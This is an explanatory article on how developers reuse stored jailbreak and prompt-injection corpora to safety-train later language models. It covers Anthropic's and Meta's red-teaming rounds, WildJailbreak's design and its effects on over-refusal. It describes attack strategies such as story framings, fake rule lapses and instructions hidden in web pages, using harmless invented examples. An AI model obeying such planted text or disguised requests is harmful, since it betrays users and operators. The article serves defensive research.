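# Reusing red-teaming attacks to train later language models

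## What is a red-teaming corpus, and what does it mean to reuse one?

A red-teaming corpus, or attack corpus, is a stored collection of attacks on language models, often with the models' replies and a rating of how well each attack worked. Developers gather the attacks by red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find inputs that make it misbehave. They add others from public competitions and from real use. Reusing a corpus means using those attacks to train or test a later model, called the successor. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) already included repair in red teaming, which it described as probing a model for harmful outputs and "then updating the model to avoid such outputs".

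### How developers make a model, and where safety training fits

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. This produces a base model, a set of weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) that continues text fluently but has had little training in how to respond to requests. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers give the model prompts with good replies to imitate. Many developers then use preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of replies with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model writes its own replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family, describes training in this order.

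Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse, answer safely or ignore planted instructions, and it can be a small part. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the Olmo 3 data mix, which has about 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning. Roughly 2.4% of these (49,965) come from WildJailbreak, an attack corpus published in 2024, and another 12,431 WildJailbreak items are among the roughly 150,000 preference pairs.

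Post-training as a whole makes a large difference to safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared Olmo 3 checkpoints on one safety benchmark and found that the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts, compared with 3.9% for the finished Instruct model. The rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, but preference tuning raised it again. The difference between the base and Instruct models does not show how much WildJailbreak contributed, because it reflects all of post-training.

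### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help it was trained to withhold. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal how films end. A user asks for a bedtime story in which an old projectionist recounts the last scene of a certain film, and the model complies. The user has found a framing that the refusal training did not cover, without overriding any instruction.

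Prompt injection exploits a different weakness, the model's difficulty in telling whose instructions to follow. In the formal setup of *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a model receives a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the application), a user message, and segments of data such as web pages, emails or tool output. It should follow the system prompt and the user, and treat the data only as material to work on. An injection places attacker-written text in the user message or the data so that the model follows it as if it had authority.

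In a direct prompt injection, the user sends the text. For example, a cookery site's system prompt tells its assistant to discuss only recipes. A visitor types that the rule lapsed this morning and asks for a poem about trains, and the assistant writes one. In an indirect prompt injection, the text is in something the model reads while doing its job. For example, a user asks for a summary of a pancake recipe, and the web page contains a line telling AI readers to end with the word "marmalade". The user never sees that line and gets a summary that ends with "marmalade". Real injections are less benign, and they are already on the web. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injections at more than 12,000 of them.

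The categories overlap, but the difference matters for training. A model can learn to resist many jailbreaks by recognising harmful requests, but this doesn't help with the "marmalade" request, because its content is harmless and only its source is wrong.

Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the model. A static attack is written in advance and replayed unchanged, as when the owner of the pancake page leaves the line as it is for the next assistant. The attack becomes adaptive if the owner notices that the assistant ignored the line, rewrites it as a formatting note from the site and tries again. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) reports tests of both kinds. In addition to benchmarks of known, published attacks, the tests included about 15,000 prompts that a security team made by running 808 seed prompts through eight strategies. In the most advanced strategy,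 another language model wrote each new turn of the conversation, for up to 20 turns, while a judge model checked whether the attack had met its goal.

A stored attack is static. When someone replays it on a different model and it still works, researchers call this transfer.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of tasks, on which an attack works. These two rates can be very different when each task allows many attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works one time in a hundred will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

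The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that credited one jailbreak method with 89% and a rival with 31%. The winning method had drawn 392 replies per request and the rival had drawn one. They then ran a test of their own, sending plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak at all, 50 times each to a Llama 2 chat model on a very random setting. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. (Many of those requests, they also point out, were not clearly harmful to begin with.)

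A person, a word-matching rule or another model must also judge which attacks succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges on the same replies from two Llama models under one attack. A human annotator found similar success rates for the two models, 4.2% for the older and 5.0% for the newer. OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge scored replies on a five-point scale, and its rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes but 1.3% if only the top score did. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are better treated as a reference point than as the truth.

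This is awkward for anyone studying successor models, because the claim that a new model resists old attacks is a comparison between two models. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their worked example, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. It still reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistake on each. A successor could look safer simply because it phrases its replies in a way that suits the judge.

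### What one record holds

A full record would let someone else replay the attack and check the result. For the pancake page, it might look like this:

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Make the summary end with "marmalade" |
| Prompt or conversation | A line in the page, posing as a formatting note, that asks for this ending |
| Setting | The system prompt, the page-reading tool, the user's request and the rest of the page |
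| Reply | A correct summary of the recipe, then "marmalade" |
| Success rating | Succeeded on one try of three; judged by searching for the word |
| Strategy | An instruction disguised as routine formatting |
| Model attacked | Name, version and date |

Real corpora tend to hold less. Each record in Anthropic's 2022 corpus, described by Ganguli and colleagues, contains the transcript, the attacker's rating of their own success from 0 to 4, the attacker's short description of what they meant to try, the model's type and size, and an automatic harmlessness score. A sample of 1,000 records also has topic tags. The corpus has no field for strategy, and the closest substitute is the attacker's description.

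The ratings are somewhat unreliable. When reviewers re-rated a sample of the same transcripts, agreement between raters was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the five-point scale to a yes or no raised agreement to 0.49. A developer who trains only on attacks rated successful is therefore relying partly on one person's opinion of what counts as success.

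Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into PICorpus, a collection of 444,498 individual attack instructions with notes on where each came from and how it would reach a model. It includes full sets of competition entries, most of which failed. In two of the competitions, only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their objective. A corpus's size alone is therefore a poor guide to how many working attacks it contains.

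For attacks on agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out tasks, the setting is the most important field for a developer to keep. The marmalade line is just a sentence on its own, so to replay the attack, a developer needs the page, the user's request and a tool that fetches the page in response to that request.

### Five things that can pass to a successor

"Reusing a corpus" can mean reusing quite different parts of it. The most limited form reuses only the prompts, and the new model writes its own replies. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes this for a small Qwen model. The developers took harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, had the model answer each one eight times, and discarded every prompt whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe, since the model could learn nothing from those.

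Full transcripts also include the older model's replies. They suit training methods that need an answer to imitate or a pair of answers to compare. But the reply in a successful attack is by definition a bad one, so someone has to write a better reply or mark the old one as an example to avoid.

A developer can also discard the wording and keep a list of strategies. Damianakis and Psounis separate what an attack asks for and how it reaches the model from how its author constructed it, and they sort the constructions into six classes:

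- manipulating the instruction itself
- faking its source
- obscuring the text
- social pressure
- invented scenarios
- dictating the form of the reply

Below these are 34 techniques and 131 variants, from which people or models can write any number of new attacks. The two authors conjecture that paraphrasing an attack can produce others that use the same strategy, but that small changes rarely produce one that uses a different strategy. If this holds for defence as well as attack, training a model on a thousand rewordings of one strategy may teach it very little about another.

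The fourth possibility is to hand over an attacker model, a language model that produces attacks on demand. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes one that writes attacks for a goal given in plain language, even if it wasn't trained on that goal. According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI has used trained attackers of this kind on every production model since GPT-5.2. Unlike a stored prompt, an attacker model can adapt to the later model it is attacking.

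Finally, developers can keep part of a corpus out of training and use it as a test set. The Qwen developers tested on WildJailbreak's evaluation set, which has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. The benign prompts test for over-refusal, which means refusing legitimate requests because they resemble attacks. A test set from the same corpus as the training data probably contains the same strategies, so a good score shows that the model learned what it was trained on, but is much weaker evidence that it can resist new kinds of attack.

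### Why a new model needs the old attacks at all

It would be convenient if safety training, once done, stayed done. But its effects live in the weights, and a new generation of model usually starts from new pretrained weights. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, state the general problem: each new pretrained version requires developers to repeat the post-training. (A minor update that continues from the old model's weights is a different matter, and may keep much of what the old model learned.)

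Lin and colleagues also tested a way around the problem. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its finished version and added the difference to a newer base model. With the changes from Llama 3.0, the base version of Llama 3.1 went from 36.4% to 83.3% on a test of following instructions, slightly above the official finished model's 80.5%. Some post-training can therefore be transferred directly, but the method works best when the models are closely related. In an experiment with successive checkpoints of one OLMo 2 model, the last checkpoint scored 65.5% on school mathematics. Adding changes from the checkpoint just before it raised that score to 77.1%, while adding changes from the earliest one lowered it to 19.6%. The main experiments measured knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, but not resistance to attack, so refusals may not transfer as well as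 mathematical ability.

In most cases, then, the successor receives material for another round of safety training, but that material describes a different model's weak points. Even repeating the same training recipe may not reproduce them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds are vulnerable to different jailbreaks.

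Whether reuse is worthwhile depends on three questions. The first is whether training on known attacks helps against new kinds of attack, not just new wordings. Wallace and colleagues doubt that it does when the set of attacks is small, and argue that models quickly overfit to the patterns in it and remain vulnerable to adaptive attackers. The second is how useful attacks found on one model remain for training later models. The third is whether automation can replace stored attacks. If a trained attacker can produce new attacks for every new model, it may make the stored ones redundant, or it may produce only a few kinds of attack and miss others that the old human attacks would have covered.

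## Which developers have trained new models on attacks against old ones?

Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 each published a detailed account of training chat models on attacks against earlier versions. The basic procedure comes from earlier work on a simpler problem, detecting offensive messages.

### Facebook's attack-and-retrain loop

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) set out to build a detector of offensive language that would still work when people tried to fool it. They had in mind the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft shut down in less than a day after users provoked it into posting racist and sexist messages. The researchers first trained a classifier, a model that only sorts messages into safe and offensive, on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier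 labeled safe. The researchers trained a new classifier on these messages and the original data, and the crowdworkers attacked again.

There were three rounds of 1,000 attacks each. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one, and each new classifier trained on the attacks from all rounds so far. The researchers held back some messages from every round for testing. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of offensive messages a classifier caught with the share of flagged messages that were actually offensive.

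| Test messages | Classifier after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 attacks | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Round 3 attacks | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |

The scores of zero occur because the crowdworkers kept only messages that had fooled the classifier being scored. The round 1 classifier scored 32.1 because it caught some of the messages that its successor missed, so retraining had fixed some weaknesses and introduced others. Retraining also lowered the score on ordinary Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0.

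Dinan and colleagues also trained a classifier on 3,000 offensive messages that people had written without trying to fool a model. It scored 41.8 on the three rounds of attacks combined, compared with 67.6 for the classifier trained on attacks. Attackers used less profanity as the rounds went on and, by the third round, more negation.

This model labelled messages but didn't write any. A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, had crowdworkers attack the chatbot itself. In 14-turn conversations, the workers tried to goad a bot into saying something offensive and marked each of its replies as safe or unsafe. The resulting corpus, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations. The researchers used 191 as a test set and most of the others to train a classifier that could screen a chatbot's messages.

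Xu and colleagues also wanted a chatbot that needed no separate filter, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove one. If offensive exchanges are deleted from the training data, the chatbot never sees abuse and may copy it back to the user. So they ran a safety classifier over the training conversations, and wherever it flagged a message or the reply to it, they substituted a harmless reply, such as an offer to talk about paddleboarding. They report that the resulting chatbot was safer than other existing ones and still engaging. Attacks influence this chatbot only indirectly, by improving the classifier used to choose which replies to replace.

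### Anthropic's 2022 corpus

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States attacked Anthropic's research models. Ganguli and colleagues gave them a short list of example topics and otherwise let them decide what to try. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some of them used templates, resending the same request with one or two words changed. This let them earn more per hour but left many near-duplicates in the corpus.

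The workers made 38,961 attacks on four kinds of model, each in three sizes:

| Kind of model | How Anthropic made it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A pretrained model shown one example conversation | 5,152 |
| Prompted | The same, but shown 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | 21,957 |
| Rejection sampling | A prompted model writes 16 replies, and a scoring model picks the two least harmful | 3,981 |
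| RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) | A prompted model trained further to raise its marks from the scoring model | 7,871 |

Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) targeted the largest prompted model, because Anthropic needed them to train the scoring model. Attackers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful. The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to break, though they tended to stay harmless by being evasive. By the scoring model's scores, larger RLHF models were harder to break than smaller ones, and prompting a model with the 14 example conversations made little difference.

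Each record includes the transcript, the ratings and an anonymous number for the attacker, which would let a later user filter out attackers who wrote from templates. Anthropic knew that the corpus had gaps. Nobody asked the models for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python. Anthropic's staff had found that asking the RLHF model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the released corpus has no such attacks.

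The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold, and they gave this expense as one reason for releasing the data to people who couldn't afford to collect it.

### How those attacks trained Anthropic's next models

At each turn of a conversation, the attacker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used these choices to train a preference model to predict which reply people would find less harmful. The preference model's scores then served as the chat model's reward in reinforcement learning. The attacks therefore affected the chat model indirectly, through the preference model, much as they had through a separate model at Facebook.

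The training data included about 44,000 comparisons from red teaming and 118,000 from ordinary requests for help. Bai and colleagues needed both kinds because a preference model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained mainly on harmlessness did equally badly at picking the more helpful one.

All but about 2,000 of the red-teaming comparisons came from attacks on the earliest, prompted model, and the rest came from attacks on rejection-sampling models. Anthropic trained new models on these attacks. In the last phase of the project, it updated its RLHF models roughly every week and collected new data from each version, but that data contained no red teaming, so the training that Bai and colleagues describe did not use attacks on the RLHF models. The new models also started from the same pretrained weights as the prompted ones,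 which makes this a weaker test of reuse than training a new generation of models on attacks against an older one.

Anthropic's method of collecting the attacks also made them harder to train on. Each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, so it tended to get worse with every turn. This helped attackers explore how badly a model could behave but produced few examples of a model handling a difficult conversation well. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise anyone collecting training data to continue from the better reply.

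Models trained only to be helpful were far easier to red-team than models also trained on red-teaming data, a result that Anthropic repeated in *Constitutional AI* (2022). That comparison measures the value of having red-teaming data, but it doesn't show whether attacks on an older model are better or worse for training than fresh attacks on the new one.

Other developers could also use Anthropic's attack data once it was public. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, lists a chat model built on Meta's first LLaMA whose developers added adversarial prompts from that data to its fine-tuning set. Those prompts had been written to attack Anthropic's models, which are unrelated to LLaMA.

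### Meta's repeated rounds

Meta repeated the cycle of attacks and retraining more times, and with more specialised attackers. According to *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of openly released models, more than 350 people took part, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. Each group focused on one type of risk or one way of attacking. After each exercise, Meta used the data in fine-tuning and in training on human feedback. The red teamers then attacked the next internal version, and the process continued for several months.

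Early versions often fulfilled requests they would otherwise have resisted if the request came as a song or a poem. Slightly later versions would say that a request was inappropriate and then fulfil it anyway. Meta reports that the latest versions no longer did this.

Meta also tracked how many prompts the average red teamer found per hour that produced a violating reply. (Meta calls this figure robustness, although a lower number is better.) For the smallest model, it fell from 1.8 to 0.45, so the average time per successful attack rose from about 33 minutes to more than two hours. Meta also found that, on average, 90% of the attacks that had succeeded in the previous exercise no longer worked on a new candidate model.

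The hourly figure is the better evidence because people were looking for new attacks on each new model. The 90% comes from replaying old attacks, some of which may have been in the new model's training data. Neither figure isolates the effect of training on the attacks, since Meta was also improving other parts of its safety training. The finished Llama 2 chat models did hold up well for their time, withstanding many kinds of attack better than any other model tested in *HarmBench*.

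### What developers disclose about current models

OpenAI's statements about its newer models cover both training on attacks and testing with them. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes turning the findings of human red teamers into automated tests that can be repeated on later models, and says OpenAI took this approach with its o1 models. It also says that attacks written by models "can then be used both for improving model safety and evaluations", but doesn't name a model trained that way. OpenAI is more definite in its later work on GPT-Red, where it reports using trained attackers on its production models.

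Developers of open models can be more specific because they publish their training data or recipes. In the Olmo 3 and Qwen examples, developers trained on prompts from WildJailbreak, a public corpus. In neither example did a developer collect attacks on its own old model and use them to train the next one.

In October 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a public competition in indirect prompt injection (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The organiser, Gray Swan, also helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stress-test models before release. Training on the winning attacks would be an obvious next step, but sponsorship doesn't establish that any of these companies has done this.

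Anthropic's 2022 paper and Meta's 2023 report do not establish that either company still works the same way. Both the models and the attacks have changed since then. A corpus of chatbot conversations contains little that would help an agent recognise a malicious instruction on a web page.

### Competitions and real users as suppliers

Gray Swan opened its competition platform, the Arena, in September 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that contestants could then break some open Chinese models within minutes, and that clever contestants could usually break models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day. Developers have since made their models much harder to break, and contestants now attack agents.

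This takes more technical skill, and Fredrikson says that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The Arena's community remains at about 15,000, which he credits to a lot of work by the company to keep people interested. The relaunched site has beginners' challenges and training certificates, partly to bring in new attackers. If capable attackers are becoming scarcer, developers have more reason to keep any existing attacks that still work on newer models.

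Competitions also produce more material than people can read. One organiser interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) had run a contest with over two million interactions and could not hire enough people to check them. Automated judges have to do most of the sorting, so any corpus built from the results will contain their mistakes.

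Attacks also come from everyday chatbot use. One interviewee searched logs of real conversations with a moderation tool, then kept only the prompts whose replies a second tool judged harmful. Another collected posts from an online forum where users discussed how to "tame" a social chatbot, and sorted them into six types of risk. Such material can reveal attacks that no red team had thought to try, but the filtered logs leave out any attack that neither tool recognised as harmful.

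### Why researchers reuse other people's attacks

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Ten had reused existing datasets to create new attacks, train or fine-tune models, or evaluate models. The researchers deliberately invited equal numbers of people who had made their own datasets and people who had reused others', so this result can't be used to estimate how common reuse is. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. The study is therefore informative about academic habits but much less informative about large developers.

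Interviewees chose their datasets mostly for practical reasons. Two had few to choose from when they did their research. Another picked a dataset that earlier papers had used, so that results could be compared fairly. These reasons have little to do with whether the attacks suit the model under study.

Reusing a dataset also meant adopting its makers' definition of harm. One interviewee screened chatbots' replies with a classifier based on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, and said the project had inherited that dataset's definition of toxicity. The dataset's labels date from 2020 and concern offensive language, so a filter based on them would not flag dangerous technical help given in polite language.

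Interviewees also complained about repetition. One who had used BeaverTails, a public set of harmful questions and answers, found that many entries restated the same harmful action. Another said much the same of AdvBench, a popular set of harmful instructions. Such repetition matters for training if Damianakis and Psounis are right that rewording an attack rarely produces a new strategy.

### Should developers publish their corpora?

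The best argument for publishing attacks is that few groups can afford to collect them on this scale. Anthropic spent at least $600,000 by its own rough estimate, and other people then trained a model on the result without bearing that cost. Early research on automated red teaming similarly started from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, as Ganguli and colleagues note. Publication also lets outsiders find errors. One of the interviewees removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he thought their labels misdescribed what counts as a violation, and he could only do this because the prompts were public.

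A published corpus can also help attackers. Ganguli and colleagues worried that theirs might reveal unknown weaknesses in deployed systems, or that someone might use it to train a deliberately harmful model. After consulting academics and representatives of three companies, they decided that the benefits were greater, but they were uneasy about deciding largely alone and wanted a neutral forum for such questions. OpenAI has raised a narrower concern, that revealing a jailbreak before it is widely known could speed up misuse. This is a strong reason to keep a new attack private while it still works on models in use, but a much weaker reason to withhold a four-year-old conversation with a research model that nobody runs any more.

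A third difficulty is that once a test set is public, developers may train on it, either deliberately or because their web data contains copies. A model may then refuse the test prompts because it has seen them before, and its score will be a poor measure of how it handles other prompts. The problem is made worse because people want comparable results, which encourages them to use the same few test sets for years. Developers can avoid this by keeping test attacks secret, but then outsiders can't check the scores.

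A reasonable compromise would be to publish old attacks for training once the models they work on are out of use, and to leave fresh test attacks with an independent organisation. Gray Swan already has part of what this would require, since it runs private arenas for developers, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual safeguards. An independent tester would still need to know which attacks a developer had trained on. Without a list of the attacks in each new model's training data, nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the resistance in its 90% figure extended beyond prompts the model had already seen.

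## How does an old attack become training data for a new model?

Suppose a developer has several thousand old jailbreaks, such as a bedtime story that got an earlier model to reveal how a film ends. Before training a new model on them, the developer removes duplicates, tries each attack on the new model, and either keeps only the attacks that still work or gives them extra weight. People or models then write a new reply to each attack, along with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The developer adds all of this to the ordinary training data, except for some attacks held back for testing.

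### What the stored attacks replace

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen because they make it, or a model like it, fail. The usual formula for it is

min over θ of E_g [ max over a in A(g) of L(θ, a) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, g is an attacker's goal (learning how the film ends), and A(g) is the set of all prompts that pursue that goal. The loss L(θ, a) is high when a model with weights θ is unlikely to give a good reply to the attack a, and E_g is the average over goals. The inner step finds the prompt that the model handles worst for each goal, and the outer step adjusts the weights to handle those prompts better. The worst prompts may be different for the new weights, so the search begins again.

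He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE*, a study of training agents against prompt injection, that strong search methods can need hundreds of trial runs for a single task, which makes them impractical for producing thousands of training examples.

A stored corpus replaces the search with the results of an earlier one. If θ_old is the earlier model's weights, the best attack its red teamers could have found for a goal is a_old(g), the prompt that maximises L(θ_old, a). Training on the corpus then means solving

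min over θ of E_g [ L(θ, a_old(g)) ]

Training on stored attacks is much easier than searching for new ones, because the attacks stay fixed while the weights change. For any weights θ, the loss on a stored attack, L(θ, a_old(g)), is at most the maximum of L(θ, a) over all attacks a, so it can understate the worst-case loss but never overstate it.

Suppose the bedtime story worked on the old model 60% of the time and a fake film quiz worked 20% of the time, so the red teamers stored only the story. On the new model, the story works 30% of the time and the quiz 50%. Training on the story might reduce its success rate to 1% and leave the quiz at 50%. If the red teamers had also stored the quiz, the training would have covered it, which is a good reason to keep an old model's second-best attacks. Real corpora are a little better than this example because red teamers usually store several attacks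 for each goal.

The most effective attack often differs between models, even closely related ones. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* tested 91 jailbreak templates on small models with one billion weights. The same template worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs that differed in the random seed used for pretraining, compared with 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed for post-training. However, the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another pretraining run with the same data. An old corpus can therefore contain many attacks that work on a new model but still be a poor guide to which works best.

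### Removing duplicates

If 500 of 5,000 stored prompts are one template with a word changed, the model trains on essentially the same attack 500 times. Some of the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 project wrote attacks this way, so a developer who reused them unfiltered would give more weight to the workers who typed fastest.

Near-identical wording is easy to detect, but a repeated strategy is harder. As He and colleagues explain, details such as email addresses and account numbers dominate any comparison of whole texts, so two injections that use the same strategy can look unrelated.

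*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the paper that introduced WildJailbreak, compares descriptions of the tricks instead. Its researchers started with 16,854 jailbreak prompts from two public logs of chatbot conversations. They used GPT-4 to separate the underlying request in each prompt from its disguise and to define every trick it found. They then merged the resulting 105,438 entries into 5,688 clusters with similar definitions. They ignored the names GPT-4 had given the tricks, because very different names often had the same definition. The final count depends on how similar two definitions must be to be merged, so 5,688 is only a rough measure of the variety of jailbreak strategies.

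### Replaying the attacks

Replaying old attacks shows which ones still work on the new model. Many will work on a freshly pretrained model because it has had no safety training, so it makes more sense to replay the corpus after a first round of fine-tuning, when the results can show what that round missed. The developer also needs several replies to each attack, because an attack that works 5% of the time will usually fail on a single try.

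Which attacks to keep depends on the training method. An attack that succeeds every time is useful for supervised fine-tuning, where the developer supplies the correct reply, but not for reinforcement learning on the model's own replies, because the model never produces a good reply to reward.

WildJailbreak filtered out prompts that had drifted off topic or become harmless, but did not require a prompt to have worked against any particular model. The Qwen developers added that check, replaying the prompts when they reused the corpus in 2025.

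### Writing a new reply

A corpus may include the old model's reply, but this is rarely a good one to imitate, even when the attack failed. The reply may be evasive or follow a policy the developer has since changed. Some replies begin by refusing a harmful request and then fulfill it. The WildJailbreak researchers found such examples in an existing training set, so they removed every refusal from that set before using it.

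Replies that human raters preferred can also be bad training targets. The same researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 base model on ordinary data plus older public safety data, including the data Anthropic released in 2022. The resulting model complied with 66.0% of direct harmful requests, compared with 59.1% for a model trained without safety data. The researchers suggest this is because preference data was designed for comparisons. A rater may prefer a reply that is still bad, and supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate it.

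The WildJailbreak researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 write a detailed refusal to each plain harmful request, and they used the same refusal as the target reply to the jailbreak versions of that request. In the film example, the request for a bedtime story would have the same target reply as "How does the film end?" This teaches the model to treat a disguised request like an undisguised one, although the reply may seem abrupt to someone who asked for a story.

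*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open post-training recipe, kept existing replies written by people or leading models and replaced those from weaker models with new ones generated by GPT-4o. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model being trained write its own safe replies, and a second model filters out bad ones. Replacing the filter with a completely different one gave nearly the same safety scores. In principle, training on replies in the model's own style should affect its other abilities less, because there is less to change.

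### WildJailbreak and its harmless look-alikes

A model that has only seen refusals paired with elaborate role-play prompts may learn to refuse elaborate role-play. WildJailbreak's design is meant to prevent this. Its roughly 262,000 pairs of prompts and replies have four parts:

| Part | Pairs | What the prompts are like |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | Direct requests that the model should refuse |
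| Plain harmless | 50,050 | Direct requests that sound dangerous, such as how to avoid bacteria in home-made sushi |
| Jailbreak, harmful | 82,728 | The plain harmful requests, disguised |
| Jailbreak, harmless | 78,706 | Harmless requests in the same disguises |

GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts. GPT-4 and another model, Mixtral, then made the jailbreak versions by rewriting each prompt with two to seven tricks drawn at random from the collection. WildJailbreak therefore reuses real users' tricks in newly written prompts, and few of its entries are attacks that anyone sent to a chatbot.

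The researchers trained Llama 2 models with seven billion weights on 300,000 ordinary examples plus different parts of the corpus. Lower numbers are better in every column of the results below.

| Safety data added | Direct harmful requests that succeeded | WildJailbreak test attacks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
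| Harmful parts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Plain parts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak parts only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

When trained without harmless examples, the model resisted almost every test attack but also refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks. Adding harmless examples reduced the refusal rate on those prompts to 1.6% and lowered resistance to attacks by 1.5 percentage points.

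A developer who tested only on XSTest, a standard over-refusal test that uses plain questions, could easily have missed the problem. The model trained only on harmful prompts refused 10.0% of the harmless questions on XSTest, and the model trained on all four parts refused 8.8%. The severe over-refusal appeared only on harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak.

The harmless examples also seem to have helped the model resist attacks from other sources. On a separate set of human-written jailbreak templates, attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time against the model trained only on harmful prompts and 14.0% of the time against the model trained on all four parts. This may be because the model has to learn to look at the request itself when the same disguise sometimes hides a harmful request and sometimes a harmless one. But the smaller mixes also contained fewer safety examples, so the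 amount of data could account for some of the difference.

Training on either plain or jailbreak prompts alone was not enough. A model trained only on plain requests failed on 57.5% of the test jailbreaks, and one trained only on jailbreak-style prompts complied with a fifth of direct harmful requests. Developers who reuse a jailbreak corpus therefore can't assume that a model that refuses disguised harmful requests will also refuse direct ones.

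### Mixing attacks with ordinary data

Training on all four parts had little effect on general ability. The model's win rate on one instruction-following test fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, and its score on a test of longer conversations rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10.

In that experiment, WildJailbreak supplied 200,000 of the 500,000 training examples. The researchers also tried smaller amounts, mixed with 150,000 ordinary examples. As few as 2,000 safety examples made a clear difference, but it took up to 60,000 to get more than 95% of replies right on average across harmful and harmless requests.

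Later developers have used about the same number of WildJailbreak prompts in much larger mixes. *Tulu 3* included 50,000 among its 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, or 5.3%. The Olmo 3 mix has nearly the same number, which makes up 2.4% of the total. All safety data accounts for about 12% of the *Tulu 3* mix. When its developers trained a version without any of the safety data, the average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge hardly changed.

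Later stages of post-training reversed some of the safety gains. For the smaller *Tulu 3* model, the safety average was 93.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 87.2 after preference tuning and 85.5 after reinforcement learning, which concentrated on skills with checkable answers, such as mathematics. This is a reason to keep some attacks that the new model already resists, because they can help it retain what it has learned, even though it may learn little new from them.

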